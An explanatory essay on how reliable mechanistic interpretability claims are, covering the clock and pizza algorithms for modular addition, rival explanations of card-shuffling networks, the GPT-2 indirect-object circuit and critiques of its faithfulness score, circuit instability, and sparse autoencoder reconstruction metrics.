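They ran several tests that could have counted against this account. A formula based on a single circle explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. When they replaced the network's output scores with the ones the clock formula predicts, its loss, a measure of error, fell by about 80 per cent, as if the formula had removed noise. Deleting any of the five circles from the outputs seriously harmed performance, while deleting everything except the five circles cut the loss by 70 per cent.

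They also used the explanation to learn something new about grokking. During training, they measured how well the network would perform with only the five circles, and this performance began to improve long before accuracy on new pairs did. The network had built the mechanism gradually, and the sudden jump in accuracy came when it lost the memorised answers.

### A different algorithm with the same accuracy

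Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on addition with 59 numbers. Some had ordinary attention heads, and others had attention fixed so that it always treated both numbers alike. Both kinds put the numbers on circles and learned to add perfectly. The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. The network with fixed attention used a different method, the Pizza.

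The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, 8 and 6 add up to 2, and the point halfway between them is inside the circle at 210 degrees. The pair 1 and 1 also adds up to 2, and its midpoint is at 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 lie on the same line through the centre. The network therefore only has to identify which line, or thin slice of pizza, the midpoint falls on.

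The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but they are opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the exact centre, which lies on every line. The Pizza's score for the right answer shrinks as the two numbers move apart on the circle. It is 1 for 1 and 1, 0.87 for 8 and 6, and 0 for 4 and 10. Extra circles help because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

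Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. In the network with fixed attention, but not in the ordinary one, confidence in the right answer depended on the distance between the two numbers, as expected from the Pizza algorithm. They also reduced the fixed-attention network to one circle at a time and compared its outputs with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula 75 per cent. A researcher who had considered only the Clock could have reported that it explained three-quarters of the variation, even though the network did not use it.

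Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp switch from one algorithm to the other. Only about 34 per cent of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These results did not contradict Nanda and colleagues' account of their own network, but researchers could no longer assume that a similar network with the same perfect accuracy worked in the same way.

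### Shuffling cards

Chughtai and colleagues wanted to extend the clock explanation to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by an operation in the set. Moving round a clock is one example, and shuffling a row of cards is another. Five cards have 120 possible shuffles, counting the one that changes nothing. In the main task, a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons receives two shuffles of five cards and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

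Their explanation used square tables of numbers called matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to every shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices of the two shuffles, multiplies them using its neurons, and compares the product with the matrix of every candidate answer. The comparison gives a number called a trace, which is highest for the right answer. For the representation that the network relied on most, the trace is the number of cards that the candidate puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. The Clock is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

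Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that a neuron's activations took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

For example, three cards can be shuffled in six ways. Two of these shuffles, doing nothing and swapping the first two cards, leave the card in place 3 where it is. These two form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. The six shuffles can be sorted into pairs by where they send the card from place 3, or by which card they bring to place 3. Each pair is a coset, the set of shuffles you get by doing some fixed shuffle after, or before, every shuffle in the subgroup.

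A network can use cosets to combine shuffles without multiplying matrices. Suppose it gives places 1, 2 and 3 the values 2, 0 and −2. It has three neurons, each of which tests whether the card from place 1 ends up in a particular place. The first shuffle contributes the value of the place it sends that card to. The second shuffle contributes minus the value of the place whose card it moves to the tested place. If these two places are the same, the card ends up in the tested place and the contributions cancel.

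For example, if the first shuffle swaps the cards in places 1 and 2, and the second swaps the cards in places 2 and 3, the card that starts in place 1 moves to place 2 and then to place 3.

| Place the neuron tests | Opening shuffle | Closing shuffle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any total other than zero rules out that place. The neuron testing place 2 fires and lowers the score of every answer that puts the card there. The total for place 1 is negative, and neurons turn negative totals into zero, so the network needs other neurons to rule out that place. With enough neurons, it can rule out every shuffle except the right one.

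### Why both explanations looked right

Chughtai and colleagues had substantial evidence. Traces from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and removing the rest did not hurt its performance. They could also read the matrix of the combined shuffle out of the neurons almost perfectly. When they deleted the directions that held it, the network did worse than guessing. They repeated the analysis on seven groups and two kinds of network, and concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm.

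The coset explanation fits nearly all of this. A trace counts the cards that a candidate puts in the right place, and coset neurons lower a candidate's score for the cards it puts in the wrong place, so the two methods produce similar scores. The readable matrix that Chughtai and colleagues recovered doesn't show which explanation is right either, because it is essentially a record of where each card lands. A network that keeps track of the cards will contain that record in some form, whether or not it multiplies matrices.

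Stander and colleagues found something the matrix explanation had not predicted. Across 228 networks for five and six cards, more than 99 per cent of neurons concentrated to some degree on cosets, and most matched them extremely closely. They also altered the networks to test particular properties of the coset mechanism, and wrote that only these experiments made them confident in it.

Those experiments turned out to be weaker than they looked. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is a prime number, that group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the networks cannot be using the coset mechanism. The accuracies moved in the same directions anyway:

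| Change to the network | Accuracy, five-card shuffles (Stander and colleagues) | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with an average of +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

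The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but passing them was little evidence for it, because networks that work differently pass them too. Stander and colleagues had intervened on 128 networks but had not included any in which their mechanism was impossible.

### How the two fit together

Wu and colleagues found that each team had described part of the same structure. With three cards, for example, the six shuffles correspond to the six ways of rotating or reflecting an equilateral triangle so that it lands on itself, with its corners as the three places. Chughtai and colleagues' matrices are these rotations and reflections, and Stander and colleagues' cosets record which corner goes where.

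The values 2, 0 and −2 in the card example could be the horizontal positions of the right, top and left corners. A neuron that responds to the horizontal position of a moved corner depends only on where the corner went, so its values follow cosets. Its values also depend on the entries of a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. With five cards, the triangle becomes five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that any single neuron with both properties must have weights of this form.

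The earlier papers did not explain how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how neurons that add their inputs and discard negative totals could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained why totals are zero for the right answer, but many sets of values have that property, and some would also give zero for wrong answers. According to Wu and colleagues, the network has at least one neuron for every pair of points (25 pairs for five cards), and all these neurons measure position along the same line. When every pair is present, the losses from discarded negative totals cancel out.

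This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues, in the original paper, had found that networks learned one four-dimensional representation far more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common one needs only 5 points, and so 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points, and so 100 of the 128 available neurons.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A third explanation could sound better than the first two and still be wrong, so Wu and colleagues used a stricter test: whether an explanation helps to prove that a network is accurate. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues had proposed this test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They tried 102 proof strategies on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list, and found that more faithful explanations led to tighter guarantees.

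The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input, which requires no understanding of how it works. A good explanation should make a quicker proof possible. Wu and colleagues' program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer in that network, then the most that the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 10 points and the differences could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must also be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the program proves nothing about that input and counts it as a failure.

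A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the real weights. At worst, the idealised network matches the real one poorly and the guarantee is useless. Wu and colleagues ran the automated search for an explanation several times for each network and kept the one with the best result. Such selection would be suspect in most interpretability work, but here it does no harm because every guarantee is valid however they found it.

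They tested 100 networks trained on five-card shuffles, which have 14,400 possible pairs of inputs:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported |

The proof saves time because the explanation is symmetric. The idealised network gives the correct answer the same lead on every input, so the program has to run it only once. The advantage grows with the size of the group. If the number of shuffles doubles and the number of neurons stays the same, running every input takes about eight times as long, while the proof takes about four times as long.

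The guarantees averaged 50.4 per cent but varied widely. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. When Wu and colleagues examined the failures, they found that many of these networks departed from the explanation. In some, the neurons did not all measure along the same line, and in others, some pairs of points were missing. Among the 55 networks without such faults, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent. The proof had therefore shown Wu and colleagues where their own explanation failed, which neither earlier team's tests had done. They claimed to understand only about half of their networks.

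A tight guarantee is stronger evidence for an explanation than a useless one is against it. Wu and colleagues had to turn the coset account into a program themselves, and they admit their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They say they could get no useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, but the 0 per cent result does not show that the coset observations were false. The running time leaves out the work of finding the explanation. Their method also could not give a meaningful limit on the network's loss, which depends on how confident its answers are and whether they are right. Larger models will be harder still because small unexplained errors add up, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key challenge.

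### Casper's hidden rules

In all of this work, the researchers chose their own tasks. Casper, who complained as part of a wider critique that people pick problems they expect to solve, set two challenges for others in February 2023. He trained two small networks on labels produced by secret rules and asked people to recover the rules. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he reports that Stefan Heimersheim, who later co-wrote the guide to activation patching, and Marius Hobbhahn solved both as a team, sooner than he had expected. Several other people who tried got stuck.

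The network in the first challenge sorted handwritten digits into two classes. The hidden rule gave the label 1 to digits very similar to one particular image or very different from it, and 0 to those in between. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered the rule and showed that the network had developed detectors for the image and for its opposite. Casper called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He also regretted publishing the image as a hint, because it let another entrant find the rule by experimenting with inputs, without looking inside the network.

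In the other challenge, a one-layer transformer sorted pairs of numbers into two classes. The labelling rule added and subtracted points according to several conditions, involving squares, square roots and the remainder after division by 8, and the class depended on whether the total was negative. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover the rule, but they showed that nearly all of the network's computation happened in its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each input. They argued that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the rule from the network, which seemed to label each pair by its similarity to pairs in the training data. They did not explain why its mistakes fell mainly along the curved boundaries between classes. Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk" and thought there was little room to improve on it.

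He concluded that successes like the modular addition result may encourage people to think that networks generally learn neat programs, when many may only be interpolating between examples. If so, researchers will often find no tidy algorithm, however good their tools are. One network is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially when it was trained on an arbitrary rule. But the challenge does show that even on a tiny task, knowing the rule behind the labels doesn't tell researchers how the network produces them. The same is true of Zhong and colleagues' networks, which learned to carry out a familiar rule, addition, in at least two ways.

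### What toy models are good for

A commenter on Casper's post defended toy problems, arguing that they require few resources, are open to more people, and let researchers study one difficulty at a time. The commenter added that new methods can mature on toy problems and that researchers can discard the ones that fail to scale. Casper replied by repeating his earlier complaints about selectively chosen tasks and poor scaling. The original researchers, Nanda and colleagues, conceded part of this, writing that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures of progress applied only to small networks on one task.

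Both sides have a point, because toy models are much better for exposing bad evidence than for showing that a method will work elsewhere. If a set of interventions cannot distinguish two mechanisms in a network with 128 neurons, nobody should trust similar interventions to do so in a language model. Successes in toy models carry over less well. Wu and colleagues' proof depends on a symmetry that few real tasks have, and Stander and colleagues point out that they found the work hard even with every possible input and a century of mathematics to help them. The shuffling networks were most useful for testing interpretability methods, a more modest purpose than Chughtai and colleagues had hoped they would serve.

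The dispute looks much more like ordinary scientific correction than a result of pressure. No benchmark ranked these explanations, and no company was selling them. Chughtai did the work on SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which may have limited his time. But Stander and colleagues, who had his paper to build on and ran more experiments, also claimed a complete explanation too early. They thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda, a co-author of the paper they were criticising, for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. Haste explains both mistakes less well than the way the teams tested their explanations. More than one mechanism fitted the evidence, and each team mainly checked whether its own explanation was consistent with the network.

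The charge is partly right, because papers in this area often claim to have "fully" or "completely" reverse-engineered a network, and a small, exact task makes that claim tempting. Chughtai and colleagues published in February 2023 and Wu and colleagues in October 2024, so correcting the claim took 20 months, even though anyone could retrain the network on a single graphics card. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with this dispute to argue for continued review after publication. For language models, where retraining is far more expensive and nobody can run every input, a mistaken explanation could easily last longer.

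## The indirect-object circuit and its faithfulness score

The most studied circuit in any language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how the model completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject.

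The team worked at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation. They scored their circuit's faithfulness at 87 per cent, meaning that on average it reproduced that share of the model's preference for the right name. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda praised the paper for illustrating how to reverse engineer real models rigorously, and called it "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

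### How the circuit picks a name

Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, 100 first names and a short list of places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 points. They chose the task partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far, cross out any that appears twice, and output the one left. In the example, the names are Mary, John and John, which leaves Mary.

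GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. To find the ones that matter, the team worked backwards from the output with a technique they called path patching. It replaces a head's activation with one from a sentence about three unrelated people, but only along chosen routes to later components. They found the heads that directly affect the final scores, then the heads that those depend on, and so on. The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds:

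| Kind of head | Number | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous-token marks |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
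| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Help to supply the answer if the name movers stop working |

Wang and colleagues tested many of these roles separately. For example, they calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

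Their most searching experiment concerned the S-inhibition heads, which could be telling the name movers to avoid a particular name or a particular place in the sentence. If the opening becomes "When John and Mary went to the store", the name to avoid is still John, but its place has changed. The team copied the heads' activations from sentences altered in this and other ways. The lead for the right name roughly followed a simple sum:

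lead ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

Each term is 1 when the signal is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and the name term is 0 when the signal concerns an unrelated person. When both signals are reversed, the formula predicts a lead of −3.30. The measured lead was −3.16, so John now led by about as much as Mary had before. The formula also shows that the model relies more on where the repeated name first appeared than on which name it is, a detail missing from the three-step procedure.

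When the team disabled all three name movers, the lead surprisingly fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. Where the circuit ends is partly the researchers' decision. They kept eight of the backup heads, a cut-off they described as arbitrary, and the abstract for an earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 28 heads in the circuit instead of 26.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

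To run the circuit on its own, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every other head with its average over sentences about three unrelated people. These averages preserve the grammar and the information that a name comes next, but not which name it should be. The circuit's average lead was 3.10 points, compared with 3.56 for the full model, which gives the 87 per cent.

An invented example with three prompts shows the calculation:

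| Prompt | Lead in the full model | Lead in the circuit | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 200% |
| Average lead | 3.33 | 3 | 90% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the leads before taking the percentage, which gives 90 per cent here. The circuit is too weak on two prompts and too strong on the third, and the errors partly cancel.

A faithful circuit can also leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer, and either one alone gives a lead of 4. A circuit with only one route scores 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which asks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike after losing the same set of heads, K:

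incompleteness = |lead of circuit without K − lead of model without K|

If K is the route that the circuit contains, the circuit's lead falls to 0, the model's stays at 4, and the incompleteness is 4. There are too many possible sets to try them all. The real circuit's incompleteness was low when the team removed heads at random or all the heads of one kind. But when they used a search algorithm to look for damaging sets, it found one with an incompleteness of 3.09. That is 87 per cent of the model's original lead, which matches the faithfulness score only by coincidence.

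Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. Backups can hide a head's importance, so the team first removed other heads, chosen to bring out its effect, and then measured how much removing the head itself changed the lead. Every head changed the lead by at least 1 per cent of the original 3.56. Removing the least important head lowered the lead from 0.45 to 0.41 in a circuit that had already lost most of its ability.

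The team also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers. Its lead was within 0.1 points of the full model's, a faithfulness of about 97 per cent. A researcher who looked only at faithfulness would have preferred it to the 26-head circuit. Wang and colleagues rejected it because they could easily show it was incomplete by removing random sets of heads or all the heads of one kind, although the search algorithm found equally serious gaps in both circuits.

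They also disclosed other limits. They studied only attention heads, and the model could no longer do the task when they removed every block of neurons after the first layer. They did not understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. A first look at the larger GPT-2 medium suggested more complicated behavior. They also omitted some checks of the duplicate-token and induction heads "due to time constraints".

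### A sentence with three names

Casper, who had criticised the field for choosing easy problems, tested the three-step procedure on a sentence outside the templates. In his example, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates. The model must complete "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". Bob and Charlie each appear twice, so the procedure crosses them out and answers "Alice", whereas GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie".

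Casper's one sentence is enough to show that the procedure does not describe how the model identifies indirect objects in general. The procedure may still be correct for the templates, which always have two people and repeat only the subject. We can't tell from the model's answer whether the same 26 heads do something more flexible than the procedure or other components handle sentences like this one. To find out, a researcher would have to run the circuit alone on Casper's sentence.

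Wang and colleagues had found a similar gap themselves. They used their explanation to predict that the model would struggle if both names appeared twice, and tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the inserted sentence repeated John instead. The prediction held on new inputs, although the team admitted that someone could have found the weakness without the explanation. But the procedure in their explanation rules out both names in these sentences, leaving no answer. The model still preferred the right name 77 per cent of the time, so something outside that procedure must have been helping.

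The paper defines its task precisely, but the name "indirect object identification" suggests a much broader ability. Even within the templates, an average can hide failures. In the online post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on all 9 million sentences that fit the half of the original templates in which the subject comes first, and found that it fails, for example, when the name is Lisa.

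### The choices behind 87 per cent

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and varied three measurement choices that a reader might easily overlook.

One choice was whether to remove whole heads or the connections between them. Removing a head affects every later component that receives its output, while removing a connection affects only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by removing heads. Removing connections gave much higher scores.

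Another choice was what to substitute for a removed activation. Activations from a single different sentence gave lower scores than averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads. Finally, Wang and colleagues had specified the words at which each head matters. Removing activations at every word instead consistently lowered the scores.

Some combinations gave scores below 0, which means the circuit favoured the wrong name. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis, with connections removed and positions respected, gave a median well above 100 per cent. A circuit with such a score favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the parts left out must on balance work against the right name. Miller and colleagues thought that Wang and colleagues would have had much less confidence in the circuit if they had seen scores like these,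 and might have included different connections.

Even the order of the arithmetic changes the score. In the invented example above, averaging the leads before calculating a percentage gives 90 per cent, while averaging the three percentages gives 118. Miller and colleagues found that the real score also rose substantially when they averaged percentages. It also depended on which name came first in the sentence and on how many sentences went into the replacement averages.

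Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. Part of this variation comes from dividing by very small numbers. If the model's lead on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000 per cent. But scores also varied widely within the middle half of the prompts. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

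If researchers set activations to zero, the circuit has to include whatever determines that a name should come next. If they instead use averages from similar sentences, the averages already carry that information, and the circuit only has to determine which name. These are different tasks, so a score is meaningful only if the researcher states which one the circuit is supposed to perform. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had used the same method. They did not argue that one method is correct.

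### Comparisons with random circuits

Casper had also wondered whether the circuit, like those in *Zoom In*, was an accident of searching. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests that partly address this. They applied three strict tests to six published circuits, two of which were in networks compiled from known programs.

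- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
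|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeating a sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in a code comment | fail | fail | pass |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness. This doesn't contradict the original minimality result, which concerned attention heads rather than connections and allowed the researchers to remove other heads before testing each one.

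The circuit did much better on a less demanding test, in which it was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. This is good evidence that the team had found something real. It does not fully answer Casper's objection, because it compares a circuit that Wang and colleagues had searched for with circuits chosen at random. A fairer control would be a circuit found by an equally thorough search in an untrained network.

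Shi and colleagues also found that the damage caused by removing a circuit is an unreliable guide. Removing the circuit did more harm than removing the entire model when they replaced activations with ones from altered sentences, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They warned that the strict tests are very demanding, and that they had not measured how often a flawed circuit would pass the equivalence and independence tests.

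### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even if a circuit passes every test, other circuits could pass them too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true.

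In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logical step, such as "both inputs are true", and found an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels per circuit. Starting with a proposed algorithm and looking for it in the network did not yield a unique explanation either. They tried only two algorithms and found both, in a total of 159 places.

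The raw count probably exaggerates the number of serious rival explanations, because a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a new circuit. But the labels conflict, and choosing the smallest circuit did not leave a single explanation. The median number of labelled circuits also rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, as language models do, but only up to about four tasks.

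Méloux and colleagues acknowledged that language models might be different, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) suggests that they are not. It proves that the same task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some very different ones must produce nearly identical outputs. If the model's answer scores clearly above the alternatives, such small differences in output don't change it.

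The circuit found can also depend on the sentence template. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all three models tested, separate searches on some pairs of variants of the indirect-object task produced two circuits that each failed on the other variant's sentences. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of a task, but removing them damages other tasks just as much. Circuits made of neurons are more specific to a task, but they share few neurons from one example to the next.

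*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites some evidence on the other side, from a study of Google's Gemma 2B model in which the circuit for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects was very similar in English and Spanish. A model may reuse a mechanism even when researchers can draw its circuit in several ways.

Whether rival circuits matter depends on what people want from an explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions from different basic entities. Any faithful circuit may satisfy someone who only wants to predict a model's answers, but someone who wants to disable a dangerous behaviour needs to know about the others, because the model may have a second route to it. Wang and colleagues designed their completeness test for that situation.

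### Circuits that change with the sample

Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand, but researchers now often use programs that score every connection and keep the most important ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), by three of the researchers who had searched the "exclusive or" networks, examines how stable the results are. The team first calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on one prompt at a time. The effects typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half of their average size. Estimates of the effects from a popular shortcut often varied by more than their average size.

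They then created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections that both contain by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of ten connections each that share five score 5 out of 15, or 0.33. Across three models and three tasks, including the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.56. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average score of 0.80.

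The search settings mattered even more. In a small Llama model from Meta, two settings gave indirect-object circuits of 9 and 6 connections that had only one in common. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, so neither was a good explanation of its behaviour. A task about choosing a later year provides better evidence, because its circuits of 10 and 28 connections shared only three, although each agreed with the model on about 80 per cent of prompts.

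Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from the existence of genuine rival circuits. Some of the instability may come from small samples or crude estimates, so more data or better methods could reduce it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average overlap across resampled datasets exceeds 0.8. This threshold would help flag unstable circuits, but a method could pass it by choosing the same wrong connections every time.

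### Did the score replace validation?

None of these studies is a failed replication. Miller and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both tested the published circuit, and neither found that it was no better than chance. They did not repeat the experiments on individual heads, so the 2022 evidence that name movers copy names still stands. The variance study tested automated searches, so it is weak evidence about a circuit built by hand. The clearest fault in the original claim is the one Casper found, that it gave a procedure for a narrow set of sentences the name of a general ability. Miller and colleagues found instead that the faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

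In the original paper, scores did more to expose weaknesses than to hide them. Wang and colleagues could have reported the 13-head circuit and its 97 per cent score, but they devised a harder test and said in their introduction that they had failed it. They also defined their measures exactly and published their code, so others could later show where the 87 per cent came from, which would not have been possible for the claim that cats and cars have nothing in common.

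The score became more of a problem in later work. Miller and colleagues point out that automated methods try to maximise faithfulness and that researchers judge these methods by how well they recover circuits such as this one. A person building a circuit by hand may notice that the smaller one scores better for the wrong reason, but a program that only maximises the score has no way to detect this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* adds that the field still has no standard process for recording and checking such choices of method.

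The omitted checks are direct but modest evidence of time pressure. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the deadline came from a conference, their employer or their own plans. The checks concerned the weights of two kinds of attention head, and would not have revealed that the faithfulness score depends on how it is measured or that other circuits might fit equally well. Researchers did not document those problems until 2024 and 2025, and they had to invent most of the tests to do so.

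## Sparse autoencoders and the reconstruction score

From late 2023 to the end of 2024, many interpretability researchers worked on sparse autoencoders, which use a learned dictionary to rebuild a model's activations. They compared each new design with the last mainly by how accurately it rebuilt the activations. In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had produced two of the leading designs, wrote that judging progress this way had slowed its research. Researchers seldom criticize their own metrics like this, so this case is the most direct test of the claim that metrics have distorted the field.

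### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder is trained to reproduce a list of activations from the model under study using only a few items from a learned dictionary. Each item is a direction in the space of activations. If the model uses only a few of its features at once, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, learning those features as the dictionary might be the best way to reproduce the activations accurately with so few items.

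The encoder chooses the description. It has one unit for each item, which works like a neuron but adds a fixed offset before negative totals become zero. The unit's output is the item's strength. In this invented example, the activations are 3 and 4, the dictionary has three items, and each unit's weights are the same as its item's direction:

| Item | Direction | Sum of products | Offset | Strength |
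|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | −4.5 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | −4.5 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The decoder multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Here it gets 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. A strength of 3 for A and 4 for B would have been just as accurate, but training favours C because of the quantity it minimises:

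loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the strengths

Researchers choose λ, which sets how heavily the loss penalises long descriptions. If λ is 1, describing the activations with C gives a loss of 5, while using A and B together gives 7. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary over hundreds of millions of activation lists to lower the average loss, without anyone specifying the features in advance.

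The penalty also makes the autoencoder learn strengths that are too low, a problem researchers call shrinkage. For example, lowering C's strength from 5 to 4.5 would raise the squared error to 0.25 but reduce the loss to 4.75.

Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained some with 73,728 items on activation lists of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 items in use at a time. Researchers usually call the items "features", which can suggest that they have already found what the model represents. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, but point out that learned features are not necessarily interpretable.

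### Measuring the reconstruction

Researchers usually report how many items an autoencoder uses on average, which they call the number of active features or L0, together with a measure of accuracy. One such measure is explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (autoencoder's squared error ÷ squared error from always guessing the average)

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average.

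The other common measure is loss recovered. Researchers put the rebuilt activations back into the language model and see how much worse it becomes at predicting text. They compare this with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with rebuilt activations − normal loss) ÷ (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If a model's loss is normally 2, but rises to 2.2 with rebuilt activations and to 12 with activations set to zero, the autoencoder has recovered 98 per cent of the loss.

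That score makes a reconstruction look better than it is, because zeroing the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction compares well. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million items on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and recovered 98.2 per cent. But GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, preferred this comparison to the percentage.

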